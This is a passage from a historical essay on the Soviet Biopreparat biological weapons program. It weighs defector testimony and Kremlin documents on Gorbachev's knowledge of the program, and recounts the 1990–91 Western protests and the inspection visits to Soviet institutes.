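The best confirmation came later, some of it from Russia. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin's government gave the United Nations a declaration stating that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, among other sites. The Russian government had no reason to exaggerate its predecessor's treaty violation. That December Urban visited the Leningrad institute and interviewed Pasechnik's successor, Yevgeny Sventitsky, who said the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. He stuck to this even when Urban told him that officials in Moscow had already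 confirmed the institute's role. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe him.

After defecting in 1992, Alibek supported Pasechnik's account, and both Wright and Saxon treat this as decisive. His support was valuable because he had supervised the whole network. But both men had worked for Biopreparat, so Alibek could more easily confirm what it did than what Pasechnik had heard about the army.

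The public learned Pasechnik's name only in January 1993. Urban wrote in the Spectator on 23 January that the British press had never printed it before, and the BBC's *Newsnight* broadcast Urban's report. Saxon also says that the British government first allowed Pasechnik to speak in early 1993. Zilinskas dates the public identification to 1994, citing Adams's longer account published that year, but the Spectator article shows that it happened in 1993. For more than three years, the British and American governments had known who their main witness was, while outside scientists, including those who had doubted the charges, had no chance to question him.

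### Alibek, Popov and Domaradskij

Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov in Kazakhstan, was an army physician and colonel who spent 17 years in Biopreparat. He never wore his uniform to work, and he carried two identity documents, one describing him as a civilian employee and one showing his rank. He moved to the Moscow headquarters in 1987 and became first deputy chief in the spring of 1988. After he reached the United States in 1992, William Patrick questioned him for the CIA. Patrick was a veteran of the old American biological weapons program and had scoffed at Meselson's estimate of the Sverdlovsk leak. Alibek also wrote a classified study of the Soviet program.

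Alibek told his story publicly in 1998, in interviews and testimony to Congress, and again in his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), written with the journalist Stephen Handelman. He was the second-ranking official of Biopreparat, the Soviet program's civilian half, although the book's cover described its account as "told from inside by the man who ran it". General Yuri Kalinin ran Biopreparat, and the army's 15th Directorate ran the program as a whole.

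Two other scientists gave accounts from different levels of the program. Sergei Popov worked on genetic engineering at Koltsovo and Obolensk, left Russia in 1992 and later gave interviews about the research. Igor Domaradskij, the biologist who recalled that the old program had nearly been closed, stayed in Russia and published a memoir in Moscow in 1995.

| Witness | Post | What he could know firsthand |
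|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | Director of the Leningrad institute | His institute's tasks, and orders and secret papers from Biopreparat |
| Alibek | Head of the Stepnogorsk plant, then first deputy chief of Biopreparat | Research, production and testing across Biopreparat; dealings with the 15th Directorate |
| Popov | Scientist at Koltsovo and Obolensk | Laboratory work and what his managers told him about it |
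| Domaradskij | Senior scientist on the interagency council, later at Obolensk | How the program of the 1970s began and who directed its science |

The four men agree on the central point that Biopreparat's institutes worked on weapons behind a civilian front. Domaradskij's testimony is especially useful because he stayed in Moscow and did not depend on a Western government for asylum. Popov later worked with Alibek in the United States, so their accounts are less independent than they may look. None of the four had served in the part of the General Staff that would have planned the weapons' use.

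### The missile claim

The most disputed part of Alibek's testimony concerns intercontinental missiles. He wrote that late in the winter of 1988 General Vladimir Lebedinsky, the commander of the 15th Directorate, summoned him to army headquarters and told him that leaders "at the highest levels" had decided to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents. The SS-18 was the largest Soviet intercontinental missile and could carry ten nuclear warheads. Three colonels from a General Staff unit that armed bombers and missiles asked how long Biopreparat would need to produce enough anthrax. Alibek wrote that he told them ten to fourteen days and never saw them again.

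Alibek's account describes a planning meeting. He knew firsthand that officers had asked him for a production schedule, but he did not claim to have seen a finished warhead there. He wrote that he had never before met anyone from the colonels' unit because his organization "paid little attention to the details of deployment". He also wrote that the Soviet Union had adapted single-warhead missiles to carry biological agents by the 1970s. He was a junior scientist in the provinces at that time, so he presumably learned this from others.

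His account of the targets has the same weakness. In *Biohazard* he wrote that the colonels did not tell him which cities they had in mind, and that New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up in later meetings. When PBS, the American public broadcaster, asked him which cities the Soviet Union had targeted, he replied that "we can assume" New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. That sounds like an inference from Soviet strategy.

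Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that researchers had found no evidence of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The only delivery systems they could document were spray tanks for medium bombers and small bomblets dropped from aircraft. Neither could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so he concluded that the targets must have been in Europe, on its periphery and in China. Alibek reportedly did not describe the missile warhead in his original debriefings, and American intelligence agencies did not believe that it existed. Work on such a warhead may have started in the 1970s and stalled before it was finished. If so, Alibek was right that the military wanted one but wrong that nobody had considered the SS-18 for this purpose before 1988.

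There are reasons to hesitate before dismissing him. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, assessed the history by Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn, which rejects the missile claim. Carus, a specialist at the US National Defense University, thought the book explained well what the Soviet military had not built. But it could describe only two weapons, the bomblet and the sprayer, and he found it "hard to believe that a program as massive as this one" had such limited means of delivery. Its sources were mostly laboratory scientists and their managers, who would not necessarily have known about a missile project in the Defense Ministry.

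Davis accepted the missile claim. When Frontline asked him about putting living organisms on an intercontinental warhead, he called it "an incredible achievement" and described the difficulties, but he did not say how he knew that Soviet engineers had overcome them. Pasechnik's evidence of a strategic program does not settle whether the claim is true either, because medium bombers could reach Britain, and an analyst in London could reasonably call the program strategic even if none of its weapons could reach New York.

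Smithson, Leitenberg and Zilinskas agree that Biopreparat was a large offensive program run for the military under a civilian cover, but they disagree about how much weight to give Alibek's account of what the generals intended. Smithson gives it more than the other two do. Her 2025 study covers the doctrine for using the weapons as well as the lives of the scientists, and it draws on Alibek for plans to use biological strikes alongside nuclear ones. Leitenberg and Zilinskas have the better case on the missiles. Alibek may well have attended the meeting he described, but the meeting is weak evidence that the Soviet military ever had the weapon.

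### How many tons

Alibek's figures for anthrax, plague and smallpox attracted as much attention as the missiles. According to the Associated Press report in CBS News' *Defector* (1998), he said that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union could have loaded hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague viruses onto intercontinental missiles at several days' notice. The reporter probably garbled the reference to plague viruses, since plague is caused by a bacterium. In *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote that the Soviet Union had stockpiled these amounts near Moscow and other cities.

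Such figures can refer to how much the plants could make or to how much the army had in storage, and the dispute over tonnage is mainly about storage. Alibek was an excellent witness on production capacity because he had run the Stepnogorsk plant himself. The American team that entered it in 1995 found a factory built for production on a huge scale, which Hoffman describes as ready to make tons of anthrax if orders came from Moscow. Leitenberg estimates that the mobilization plants together could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year, which is more than Alibek's figures for the stockpile.

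Alibek's evidence about the stockpiles is thinner. Biopreparat developed weapons and handed them to the Defense Ministry, and he wrote that the army kept its smallpox in bunkers at military plants. He also wrote that Russia had since destroyed the stockpile, so nobody could measure it. At the 1988 meeting, the colonels asked how long it would take to grow new anthrax from seed stock, which is an odd question if hundreds of tons were already in storage. Alibek might explain this by saying that they wanted a more potent version he had recently developed, which the army did not yet hold in quantity. Even so, the standby plants suggest that the army did not intend to store everything it would need in a war.

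Press reports also caused confusion. Pasechnik became known for revealing a "super plague", and Wright's obituary says that by 1987 the Soviet Union could produce enough of it every week to kill half a million people. But in 1993 Pasechnik told Urban that experiments to develop a plague resistant to antibiotics had not succeeded by the time he left. Davis explained that "super plague" was shorthand for several efforts to make disease agents better weapons. He didn't know whether Soviet scientists had finished the work, but assumed they had done so or come close. Some of the obituary's certainty thus came from journalists simplifying Pasechnik's cautious account. The two defectors agreed reasonably well on Biopreparat's size. Urban's article gives it 25,000 employees in the 1980s, somewhat below the figures of 30,000 to 40,000 that trace back to Alibek.

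### What an insider could and could not know

American officials reached a similar view of Alibek in the 1990s. They considered him credible on the structure of the program between 1975 and 1991 but less reliable on political and military matters that he knew only secondhand, CBS News reported. His claim that Mikhail Gorbachev signed a five-year plan for the program concerns a decision made well above his level, so it needs checking against Kremlin papers. The distinction between firsthand and secondhand knowledge is also useful for judging the other witnesses.

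Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, which the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made, according to Zilinskas's 2016 paper for the National Defense University. No defector from the Defense Ministry's institutes spoke publicly. In his 2006 article, Zilinskas called the ministry's part of the program the larger and more important one. The defector Alibek told Congress in 1998, in a statement titled *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, that Biopreparat had employed over half of the program's staff. Both could be right if Zilinskas meant weapons and stocks. In that case, the defectors described the part of the program with the most people and knew much less about the part that would have used its products.

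Secrecy could also make an honest insider wrong about the purpose of his own work. The Soviet Union ran a real defensive program, code-named Problem 5, mainly through the Ministry of Health's anti-plague institutes. Biopreparat's closed legend presented the offensive program, code-named Ferment, as part of Problem 5. According to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's scientists therefore knew about Problem 5, but scientists on Problem 5 were not told about Ferment, except possibly some institute directors. A Problem 5 scientist could truthfully have told a foreign inspector that he had only ever worked on defense. Investigators would face the same difficulty with engineers in a compartmentalized AI project.

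The defectors also had reasons to shape their accounts. Pasechnik said he didn't know his work violated a treaty until after he defected. Other Biopreparat scientists have said similar things, but a man in his position would also want people to believe it. Britain gave him asylum and ten years' work at a government research center before he started his own company.

Alibek's rewards were larger. He left Battelle, an American research contractor, for a company that sought broad protection against many germs. *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, a Los Angeles Times investigation of his business and public statements, put the grants and contracts at about $28 million. He was also raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine and hoped to sell its products to the American emergency stockpile. He told the newspaper that a biological attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people.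 Philip Russell, a retired army general and vaccine specialist, complained that some of what Alibek presented as knowledge turned out to be hearsay.

This does not show that Alibek lied. He gave his first account to American officials in 1992, before he had a company to promote, and the parts that others could check at Stepnogorsk held up well. The missile warhead claim, if it was indeed missing from those debriefings, is more doubtful because it became prominent in 1998 and 1999, when he was a public figure with a book to sell and a career in biological defense. His early claims about his own work therefore deserve more trust than his later claims about other people's.

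Despite these faults, the insiders supplied evidence that nobody else could. According to FAS's summary of their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned "far more" from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records. A visitor could see a test chamber and be told it was for vaccines, but Pasechnik had read the secret papers that gave its purpose, and Alibek had met with officers who wanted to know how soon they could have the anthrax.

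## What the Kremlin's own papers show about Gorbachev

Pasechnik and Alibek knew Biopreparat from the inside, but neither took part in the Politburo's discussions. The best evidence about those discussions comes from Vitaly Katayev (often spelled Kataev), who designed aircraft and rockets until 1974, when he moved from a missile bureau in Ukraine to the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee in Moscow. He became one of two deputies to Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who supervised the defense industry. For nearly two decades he kept handwritten journals of technical notes on warheads, missiles and arms talks, and he saved thousands of pages of official documents.

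Katayev gave half of this collection to the Hoover Institution, a research library at Stanford University. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post, arranged to move the other half there from Russia, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009). The Hoover Institution's catalog entry, *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, lists 20 boxes dated 1966 to 2001. Hoffman's 2011 lecture *The Dead Hand* put the total at more than 10,000 pages. In 2010 he published English translations of eight documents about biological weapons, written between December 1989 and August 1990.

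Hoffman warned that the collection is neither comprehensive nor systematic, and that some papers are fragments or drafts. A draft shows a proposal, which may differ from what the leaders approved. The collection also reflects where Katayev worked. The Hoover Institution's *Biographical File 1966-1999* lists his notes on meetings in Zaikov's office, but these start in 1988, three years after Gorbachev took power. Katayev also helped to keep the program secret, so he was not a neutral observer.

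Historians have no comparable records from the Defense Ministry, its 15th Directorate or the KGB. They are unlikely to get any soon, because Russia has gone back on Yeltsin's admission and, according to FAS, officially maintains that the Soviet Union had no offensive program. The Katayev papers are therefore good evidence of the documents Zaikov handled but poor evidence of what the generals told one another.

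### Preparing for inspectors

The earliest relevant discussion was in November 1986. In lecture slides hosted by the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg attributes it to the talks on banning chemical weapons. Soviet leaders expected those talks to bring foreign inspectors into the country, and a team looking for nerve gas might have found equipment for filling bomblets with germs. The Politburo drew up a timetable for destroying all the stocks and the filling lines within 18 months.

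That schedule would have ended in the spring of 1988. The Defense Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990, and Leitenberg told Congress that the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The timetable did not cover advanced research. Production also continued, and officials expected it to last until mid-1991.

Destroying stocks while continuing production could have made sense, because the standby plants could have rebuilt the stocks before a war and were much easier to explain to an inspector than the filling lines. A leader who wanted to end the program in stages might also have started with the stocks, but he would presumably have set a date for ending the research, and Leitenberg found no order to stop it.

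On 27 July 1989, General Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, addressed a Politburo commission while Katayev took notes. Kalinin called biological weapons the poor man's atom bomb and compared the costs of different weapons, apparently for attacking the same area: $2,000 with conventional arms, $800 with nuclear, $60 with chemical and $1 with biological. After that, nobody on the commission could have believed that Biopreparat worked only on medicines and defenses. Hoffman reproduces the figures but does not say that Gorbachev was present.

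### The quarrel over Sverdlovsk

Pasechnik defected three months later, and Soviet officials prepared for awkward questions. Hoffman's first document is a draft note of 19 December 1989 on the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The note records that senior officials had discussed the matter and decided to keep blaming natural causes. It also hints that the army compound might have had something to do with the outbreak, so the writer may not have believed the official story.

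On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry, under Eduard Shevardnadze, circulated a draft Central Committee resolution to 15 people. The draft proposed telling Western governments that Moscow was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident, and offering to exchange some information with the United States on it and other biological questions. This was a small step, since the ministry did not propose to admit anything about weapons.

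Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and he opposed any exchange with the Americans because it would contradict every Soviet statement that the country had never had biological weapons. Honest information could have contradicted those statements only if they were false. Yazov may have meant only that an investigation would look like a confession, but he was still asking the government to protect its earlier denials instead of checking them.

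The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, apologized for "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and the passage was removed from the resolution. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. The 15 recipients were presumably senior Soviet officials, so the two staff members were objecting to a disclosure inside their own government.

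Karpov's retreat did not mean that he believed the denials. Later that year Alibek brought him the reply that Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission had written to a Western protest. In a conversation quoted in the University of Maryland slides, Karpov said that he knew what Alibek did and that nothing in the reply was true.

The leadership had reversed itself on another military secret. In February 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist, proposed inviting American scientists and journalists to Sary Shagan, a test site where the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of developing powerful laser weapons. Hard-liners objected that the lasers were outdated and that the Americans would not believe what they saw, and the Central Committee rejected the idea. In July 1989, however, Velikhov took a group there. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who went, called what he found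 "sort of a relic". Opening Sary Shagan caused Moscow some embarrassment but disproved an American accusation, whereas an honest account of Biopreparat would have confirmed one.

### Zaikov's letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a secret protest based on Pasechnik's information. Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation. Zaikov's reply the next day, a three-page letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze, is the most important document in the collection.

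Zaikov wrote that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had 12 "recipes", meaning preparations of disease agents for use as weapons, along with the means of using them. He was admitting a violation of the treaty, which had been in force for ten years. His count seems fairly accurate, since Leitenberg lists 13 agents that the Soviet Union had tested by 1990.

The rest of the letter was less honest. Hoffman says Zaikov put "a very selective spin" on the program's history and activities, and concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president. Leitenberg also found disinformation in the letter, and a claim that the United States was doing the same thing.

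Soviet intelligence had little evidence for that claim. Alibek and Handelman describe a Kremlin meeting in March 1990 at which Alibek asked two intelligence generals, one from the KGB and one from the army, to name American weapons sites. A few weeks later the generals returned with places he already knew to be closed or harmless, and he concluded that they had only gone through old files. Zaikov may not have known about this, but anyone in Moscow who wanted to check the claim before repeating it to Gorbachev could have found out how weak it was.

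On the day he sent Gorbachev his account of the biological program, Zaikov also submitted a note with instructions for talks during a visit by James Baker, the American secretary of state, whose government had complained about the program. Yazov, Shevardnadze, KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and Alexander Yakovlev, a reformer close to Gorbachev, submitted it with him. The Politburo approved the note on 16 May, according to the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990).

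On 27 and 30 July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft what Shevardnadze would tell Baker at their next meeting. Hoffman published a draft and the talking points that Shevardnadze used on 1 August. The talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." This was false as an answer to a complaint about a whole weapons program, though the drafters might have defended it as narrowly true if the army had by then destroyed most of its finished stocks. Shevardnadze had received Zaikov's letter 11 weeks before he used the talking points. In his memoirs he alluded to the episode as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and added that lying is always unproductive.

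Some Soviet journalists had become bolder than the Foreign Ministry. In *Military Secret*, published in the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* on 22 August, Zenova (1990) demanded an investigation of the Sverdlovsk deaths. Shevardnadze's ministry had wanted to announce an investigation in January, but Yazov had stopped it.

### Did he approve the program?

Alibek makes the most serious accusation against Gorbachev. In *Biohazard* he writes that Kalinin put him in charge of a smallpox project in December 1987. Alibek read his instructions in the KGB archive at Biopreparat's headquarters, in a secret five-year plan, ending in 1990, for developing biological weapons. He says Gorbachev signed the plan "in his characteristic scrawl", and he calls it the most ambitious program his agency had ever received. It included a new virus production plant, a new military plant near Kirov and more money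 for the institute at Koltsovo. He puts the total funding at over a billion dollars by the end of the decade.

Alibek does not say when Gorbachev signed. A plan ending in 1990 would have started in 1986, so he probably signed around the start of that year. Alibek's account only establishes that he signed between March 1985, when he took office, and December 1987, when Alibek read the plan. Alibek is also careless with dates here, placing the start of Gorbachev's time in office in March 1986, a year late.

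This claim deserves more weight than Alibek's story about missiles. He says he read the document himself in order to carry it out, and he saw some of its results when he visited Koltsovo, where dozens of new laboratory and production buildings had gone up. His account is also compatible with the Politburo discussion of November 1986, since the leaders could have funded new research and new plants while planning to get rid of the old stocks.

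But nobody has produced the plan, and the claim that Gorbachev signed it rests only on Alibek's memory of a signature he had seen more than ten years earlier. Hoffman, who worked through Katayev's papers, still describes Gorbachev's role before May 1990 as unclear. Even if Gorbachev did sign the plan, there would be some doubt about how much he understood. He was new to the job, the military had probably prepared most of the plan before he arrived, and Soviet leaders signed many papers. The number of papers is a weaker excuse here, because Alibek describes a document devoted to biological weapons rather than a few lines in the national budget.

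### Was he misled?

There is good evidence that officials deceived Gorbachev. Zaikov's letter contained false information, and the Defense Ministry repeatedly missed the deadlines for destroying its stocks. Leitenberg told Congress that military officials "habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo", and he adds in the University of Maryland slides that the KGB controlled the information that reached Gorbachev.

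Alibek's memoir gives an example from the spring of 1990. He persuaded Kalinin that Biopreparat would be safer if it gave up offensive work, and helped draft a four-paragraph decree for Gorbachev to sign. The first paragraph ended Biopreparat's role as an offensive weapons agency. Kalinin telephoned Gorbachev's office every day for weeks. An aide said dozens of papers arrived daily and he did not know how to get Gorbachev to look at this one. Kalinin received the decree on 5 May, but somebody had added a paragraph instructing Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready for further production.

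Alibek suspected a colleague, Colonel Davydov, who did not answer when asked. Kalinin was pleased with the result and said that "everyone gets to do what he wants to do". Alibek used the decree's first paragraph to order the dismantling of a test chamber at Stepnogorsk. Other managers used its last paragraph, and construction of a new building for growing viruses at Koltsovo went ahead. Headquarters never sent the decree to the institute directors.

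If the story is accurate, Gorbachev may have signed permission to keep the program while thinking he was closing it. But Alibek does not say who signed the final version or whether Gorbachev had read the added paragraph. The story also makes Gorbachev harder to defend, because if he approved an end to Biopreparat's offensive work on 5 May, he knew about that work nine days before the ambassadors complained about it.

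After 15 May 1990 Gorbachev could not plead ignorance, because he had Zaikov's statement about the 12 recipes in writing. Hoffman reports that on 8 June Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that his country apparently had facilities in this field "but not quite in this direction". In March 1991 he asked Baker whether it might all be "fantasy". Leitenberg says the Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program while he was denying it. Zaikov's letter justifies that judgment for the period after May 1990.

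Officials could still have misled him about whether the work was continuing, perhaps by assuring him that the military was shutting everything down. Hoffman lists this among the possible explanations. In that case Gorbachev lied about the program's past but mistakenly believed it was ending. Leitenberg, however, counts him among only four people who "know everything", along with Yazov, Zaikov and Kryuchkov. Leitenberg doesn't say whose phrase that was, and it fits badly with his own statement that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev. The four probably knew that the program existed and roughly how large it was, but probably not all of them knew what each institute was doing.

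### Was he too weak to stop it?

Leitenberg's explanation, which he presents as apparently the best available, is that Gorbachev knew about the program but was too weak to close it. When the protests began, the Warsaw Pact was breaking up, Germany was reuniting and the Baltic republics were demanding independence. Moscow was short of food, and Yeltsin was becoming a rival. By late 1990 Gorbachev had turned to the KGB and the military for support, which made it harder to give them an order they disliked. In his University of Maryland slides, Leitenberg calls the Gorbachev of this period "gullible, harrassed and indecisive".

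Western observers saw the same decline at the time. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador, described Gorbachev in May 1990 as "less a man in control than an embattled leader", according to the National Security Archive (2020). Hoffman also dates Gorbachev's loss of power from 1989, but treats it as only one of several possible explanations. Yazov and Kryuchkov, two of the three men who shared the secret with Gorbachev, helped lead the coup against him in August 1991.

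But weakness cannot explain the earlier years. Gorbachev was near the height of his power in November 1986, when the Politburo decided to destroy the stocks and keep the research. Over the next two years he overruled his generals on missiles and troop numbers, and he was still signing arms treaties over their objections in 1991. He could defeat the military on questions he cared about and was willing to fight over in public.

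The hard-liners may also have been divided. Alibek reports that Kryuchkov, the KGB chairman, wanted to shut the program down, and Alibek took the idea for his own decree from a memo Kryuchkov had written. Kryuchkov may only have wanted to remove the evidence before inspectors found it. Even so, Gorbachev had at least one powerful potential ally, and Alibek's account of a decree held up on an aide's desk suggests inattention as much as fear.

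Gorbachev had other priorities. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Hoffman argued that Gorbachev's achievements in ending the Cold War grew out of his desire for radical change at home. Nuclear arms were the greatest danger and took up most of his negotiating time, while the biological program was cheap and so secret that few people in the government were allowed to discuss it. Admitting to it would also have damaged the trust on which his foreign policy depended, which made him, in Hoffman's phrase, a "prisoner of his own image". By 1990 he would have had to explain why Soviet officials had kept filing false declarations under the BWC after he took office.

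Hoffman also lists the possibility that Gorbachev wanted something in reserve against the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Gorbachev's other decisions count against this. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* recounts that Soviet designers brought him a huge plan for a space defense within months of his taking office, and he refused to build it. Early in 1986 he said the country should not impoverish itself further through defense spending. Kalinin's price list might have appealed to a leader who thought that way, but Hoffman presents the idea only as a possibility.

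*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) says in its abstract that Gorbachev "tried to end the program". The Katayev papers support only a narrower claim, that the leadership tried to get rid of the stocks and filling lines before inspectors arrived. The best evidence that Gorbachev wanted more than that is the decree of May 1990. This evidence comes from Alibek, who also describes how the decree's last paragraph undid the first. Funding also continued. In 1990 the general who handled military programs at the state planning agency told Alibek that he had 300 million rubles for Biopreparat that year and needed projects to spend it on. When Alibek suggested civilian medicine, the general dismissed the idea.

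Gorbachev therefore knew about the program by May 1990 at the latest, and probably much earlier. His political weakness helps explain why he didn't confront the military after the Western protests, but he had also tolerated the program when he was strong.

### What the papers cannot decide

How early Gorbachev knew depends largely on the discussion of November 1986. Leitenberg attributes it to the Politburo, which the general secretary normally chaired. If Gorbachev attended, he knew three and a half years before Zaikov's letter. But the Politburo handled much of its military business through commissions and through papers that members approved without meeting. The published accounts do not include an attendance list for 1986 like the one Katayev kept for a later meeting.

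The papers also don't record what people told Gorbachev in person. A leader who wanted to be able to deny something would have asked about it aloud, and officials who wanted to mislead him could have done so without leaving a record. Zaikov's letter has survived because Gorbachev needed a written answer quickly after the ambassadors' visit. Its selective contents could mean that Zaikov was deceiving him, or that both men wanted a version on file that Gorbachev could use with foreigners. The text alone doesn't show which.

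Other records might settle some of this. The Defense Ministry should have the requests for extensions and the reasons it gave for them. The plan Alibek says he read, if it still exists, would show whether and when Gorbachev signed it. In 1987 it was in the KGB's archive on the third floor of Biopreparat's headquarters.

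## The secret protests and the site visits, 1990 to 1996

By the end of 1989 the British and American governments knew the outline of Pasechnik's story. They took it to Gorbachev in private, hoping that he would close the program without a public quarrel. Under their pressure, the Soviet Union let Western scientists visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and the scientists left convinced that their hosts had lied. Later visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said about the past, but neither government found out whether Russia had ended the program.

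### Protests in private

According to Hoffman, Bush did not raise the matter when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, less than a month after the Berlin Wall fell. The two men had Germany's future and Gorbachev's waning power at home to discuss, and the British had been questioning Pasechnik for only about five weeks.

Until then, American diplomats had asked Moscow much narrower questions. A cable from the U.S. Department of State (1989) concerns a military facility at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials had given the wrong location for it in August 1988 and corrected the error that December. The department thought the latest Soviet response provided "a useful basis" for asking more questions. The cable also quotes what appears to be a Soviet request for information on American laboratories with Defense Department contracts, which suggests that Soviet officials were already responding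 to questions about their laboratories by asking about American ones.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint formal protest to several officials. One was Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy, who took detailed notes. The ambassadors told him that they had information about a large, secret biological weapons program and that their governments wanted to settle the matter without public discussion.

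Three days later James Baker joined Shevardnadze on a sightseeing trip to the monastery at Zagorsk, northeast of Moscow. Their only aides in the limousine were two interpreters. Baker handed over a short paper on what the United States knew. He recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Shevardnadze should already have known otherwise, because two days earlier Zaikov had addressed his letter about the program to both him and Gorbachev. The army's virus institute, one of the places the Americans most wanted to know about, was also in Zagorsk.

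Bush finally spoke to Gorbachev about the program on 2 June, in a private conversation at Camp David, the presidential retreat. That day he told reporters about talks on regional problems and a relaxed evening (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Exchange With Reporters Following Meetings at Camp David*). Thatcher challenged Gorbachev in person six days later.

In July Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper, and Shevardnadze replied on 1 August. His talking points, published in English under the heading *Biological weapons*, acknowledge that the Soviet Union's "credibility and prestige" were at stake and claim that "at the present time" no Soviet activity breached the convention. That wording would have let Moscow admit to past work later without contradicting itself. But the claim was false even about the present, because research and production continued that summer.

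### Why they kept it quiet

Both Western governments had a lot to lose from a public row. Documents from the June summit, published by the National Security Archive, show that Bush and Gorbachev had much else to discuss, including German unification. Bush needed Gorbachev's agreement on Germany, and neither Western government wanted to weaken him further. A public charge backed by a defector would have helped Gorbachev's rivals, who could have accused him either of lying or of giving in to foreigners. It would also have given American senators a reason to vote against the arms treaties Bush was negotiating, since Moscow was violating a treaty it had already signed.

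The accusation was public. American administrations had been telling Congress since 1984 that the Soviet Union had an offensive program. Washington repeated the charge in its 1990 compliance report and again at a 1991 conference of the BWC's members, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by an American nonproliferation group. The two governments kept the evidence secret, including the names of the institutes, the scale of the work and the fact that they had a witness. To anyone who had distrusted American claims since the yellow rain affair, the 1990 charge looked much like the one from 1984.

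Some of the harm from this secrecy fell on the other members of the BWC. At the 1991 conference they agreed on new voluntary declarations, including one on past weapons programs, without knowing what British and American scientists had found in Soviet laboratories earlier that year. Shevardnadze and Gorbachev also risked less by lying in private, where only a few foreign officials would catch them.

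There is also a good argument for protesting in private. The United States raised Sverdlovsk publicly in 1980, and Moscow stuck to its tainted-meat story for more than a decade. The private protest of May 1990 got foreign scientists into Soviet laboratories eight months later. Privacy probably made it easier for Gorbachev to invite them, although the change in Soviet politics mattered too.

The case for silence was therefore reasonable in 1990. It was weaker after Soviet officials deceived the visitors in person in January 1991, but London and Washington still kept the reports classified.

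### Four institutes in January 1991

*The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) is the fullest public account of the visits. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all of them, drew on what he saw, but he was also an official of one of the governments making the accusation, and the team's own reports remain secret. Alibek, who was on the Soviet side, later confirmed Kelly's main point.

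Gorbachev's invitation came without conditions, according to Kelly. Officials then spent months negotiating how long each visit would last, what the visitors could record, which vaccinations they needed, how many people could come and where each site began and ended. The hosts had to describe the sites in advance so that both sides could prepare. Kelly thinks the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and to work out a cover story for each institute.

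The team had at most 15 members, including interpreters and logistics staff. The only earlier inspections of suspected biological weapons sites were technical visits that a European defense organization made in West Germany in the 1950s and 1960s. The team's members were experts in their own fields, but few had experience verifying arms agreements.

They went to the four institutes that Pasechnik knew best: Obolensk, Koltsovo, the immunology institute at Lyubuchany and his own former institute in Leningrad. The trip tested his account as well as the Soviet government's. He had told the British what each building was for, and the visitors could compare his description with what they saw and what their hosts told them.

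At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and away from some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. They cited quarantine rules, a reason Kelly calls spurious. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built to withstand explosions. Kelly believes the officials knew a closer look would expose them.

A member of the technical staff at Koltsovo admitted that the institute was doing research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted this. The World Health Organization had declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to keep the virus. The officials could not explain why Koltsovo had it, or account for experiments with related viruses in one of the institute's test chambers.

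At Leningrad the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects. They described some enclosed milling machines as equipment for grinding salt, and misrepresented the institute's work on plague.

A laboratory that handles plague does have quarantine rules, so a locked door at Obolensk could have had an innocent reason, even if Kelly was right to doubt that explanation. The smallpox exchange was much stronger evidence, because the staff and their superiors gave conflicting answers about whether the building contained smallpox. Even a visitor who had never heard of Pasechnik would have noticed the contradiction.

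Kelly doesn't list what the managers removed before the visitors came. Alibek said after his defection that there had been deception before and during the visits. A large test chamber is harder to move than documents or cultures, which may be why the chambers caused so many of the arguments. The visitors could not examine documents, and the two sides disagreed over whether the visitors could take samples. Conversations were stilted, and the schedule left no time to pursue the important points.

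The team found no weapon or document that would have proved the case alone, or in Kelly's phrase, no "smoking gun". It did find large laboratories whose stated purposes did not explain their equipment. Hoffman writes that the visitors left with even deeper suspicions of a massive program.

### The Soviet visit to the United States

By late 1990 Soviet negotiators had begun to ask for visits in return. Kelly thinks they had domestic reasons. The directors of secret institutes were shocked at having to admit foreigners, and they may have accepted it more readily if Soviet scientists could inspect American laboratories too. The British opposed the idea because it treated the two sides as equally suspect, although a defector had described a secret program only on the Soviet side.

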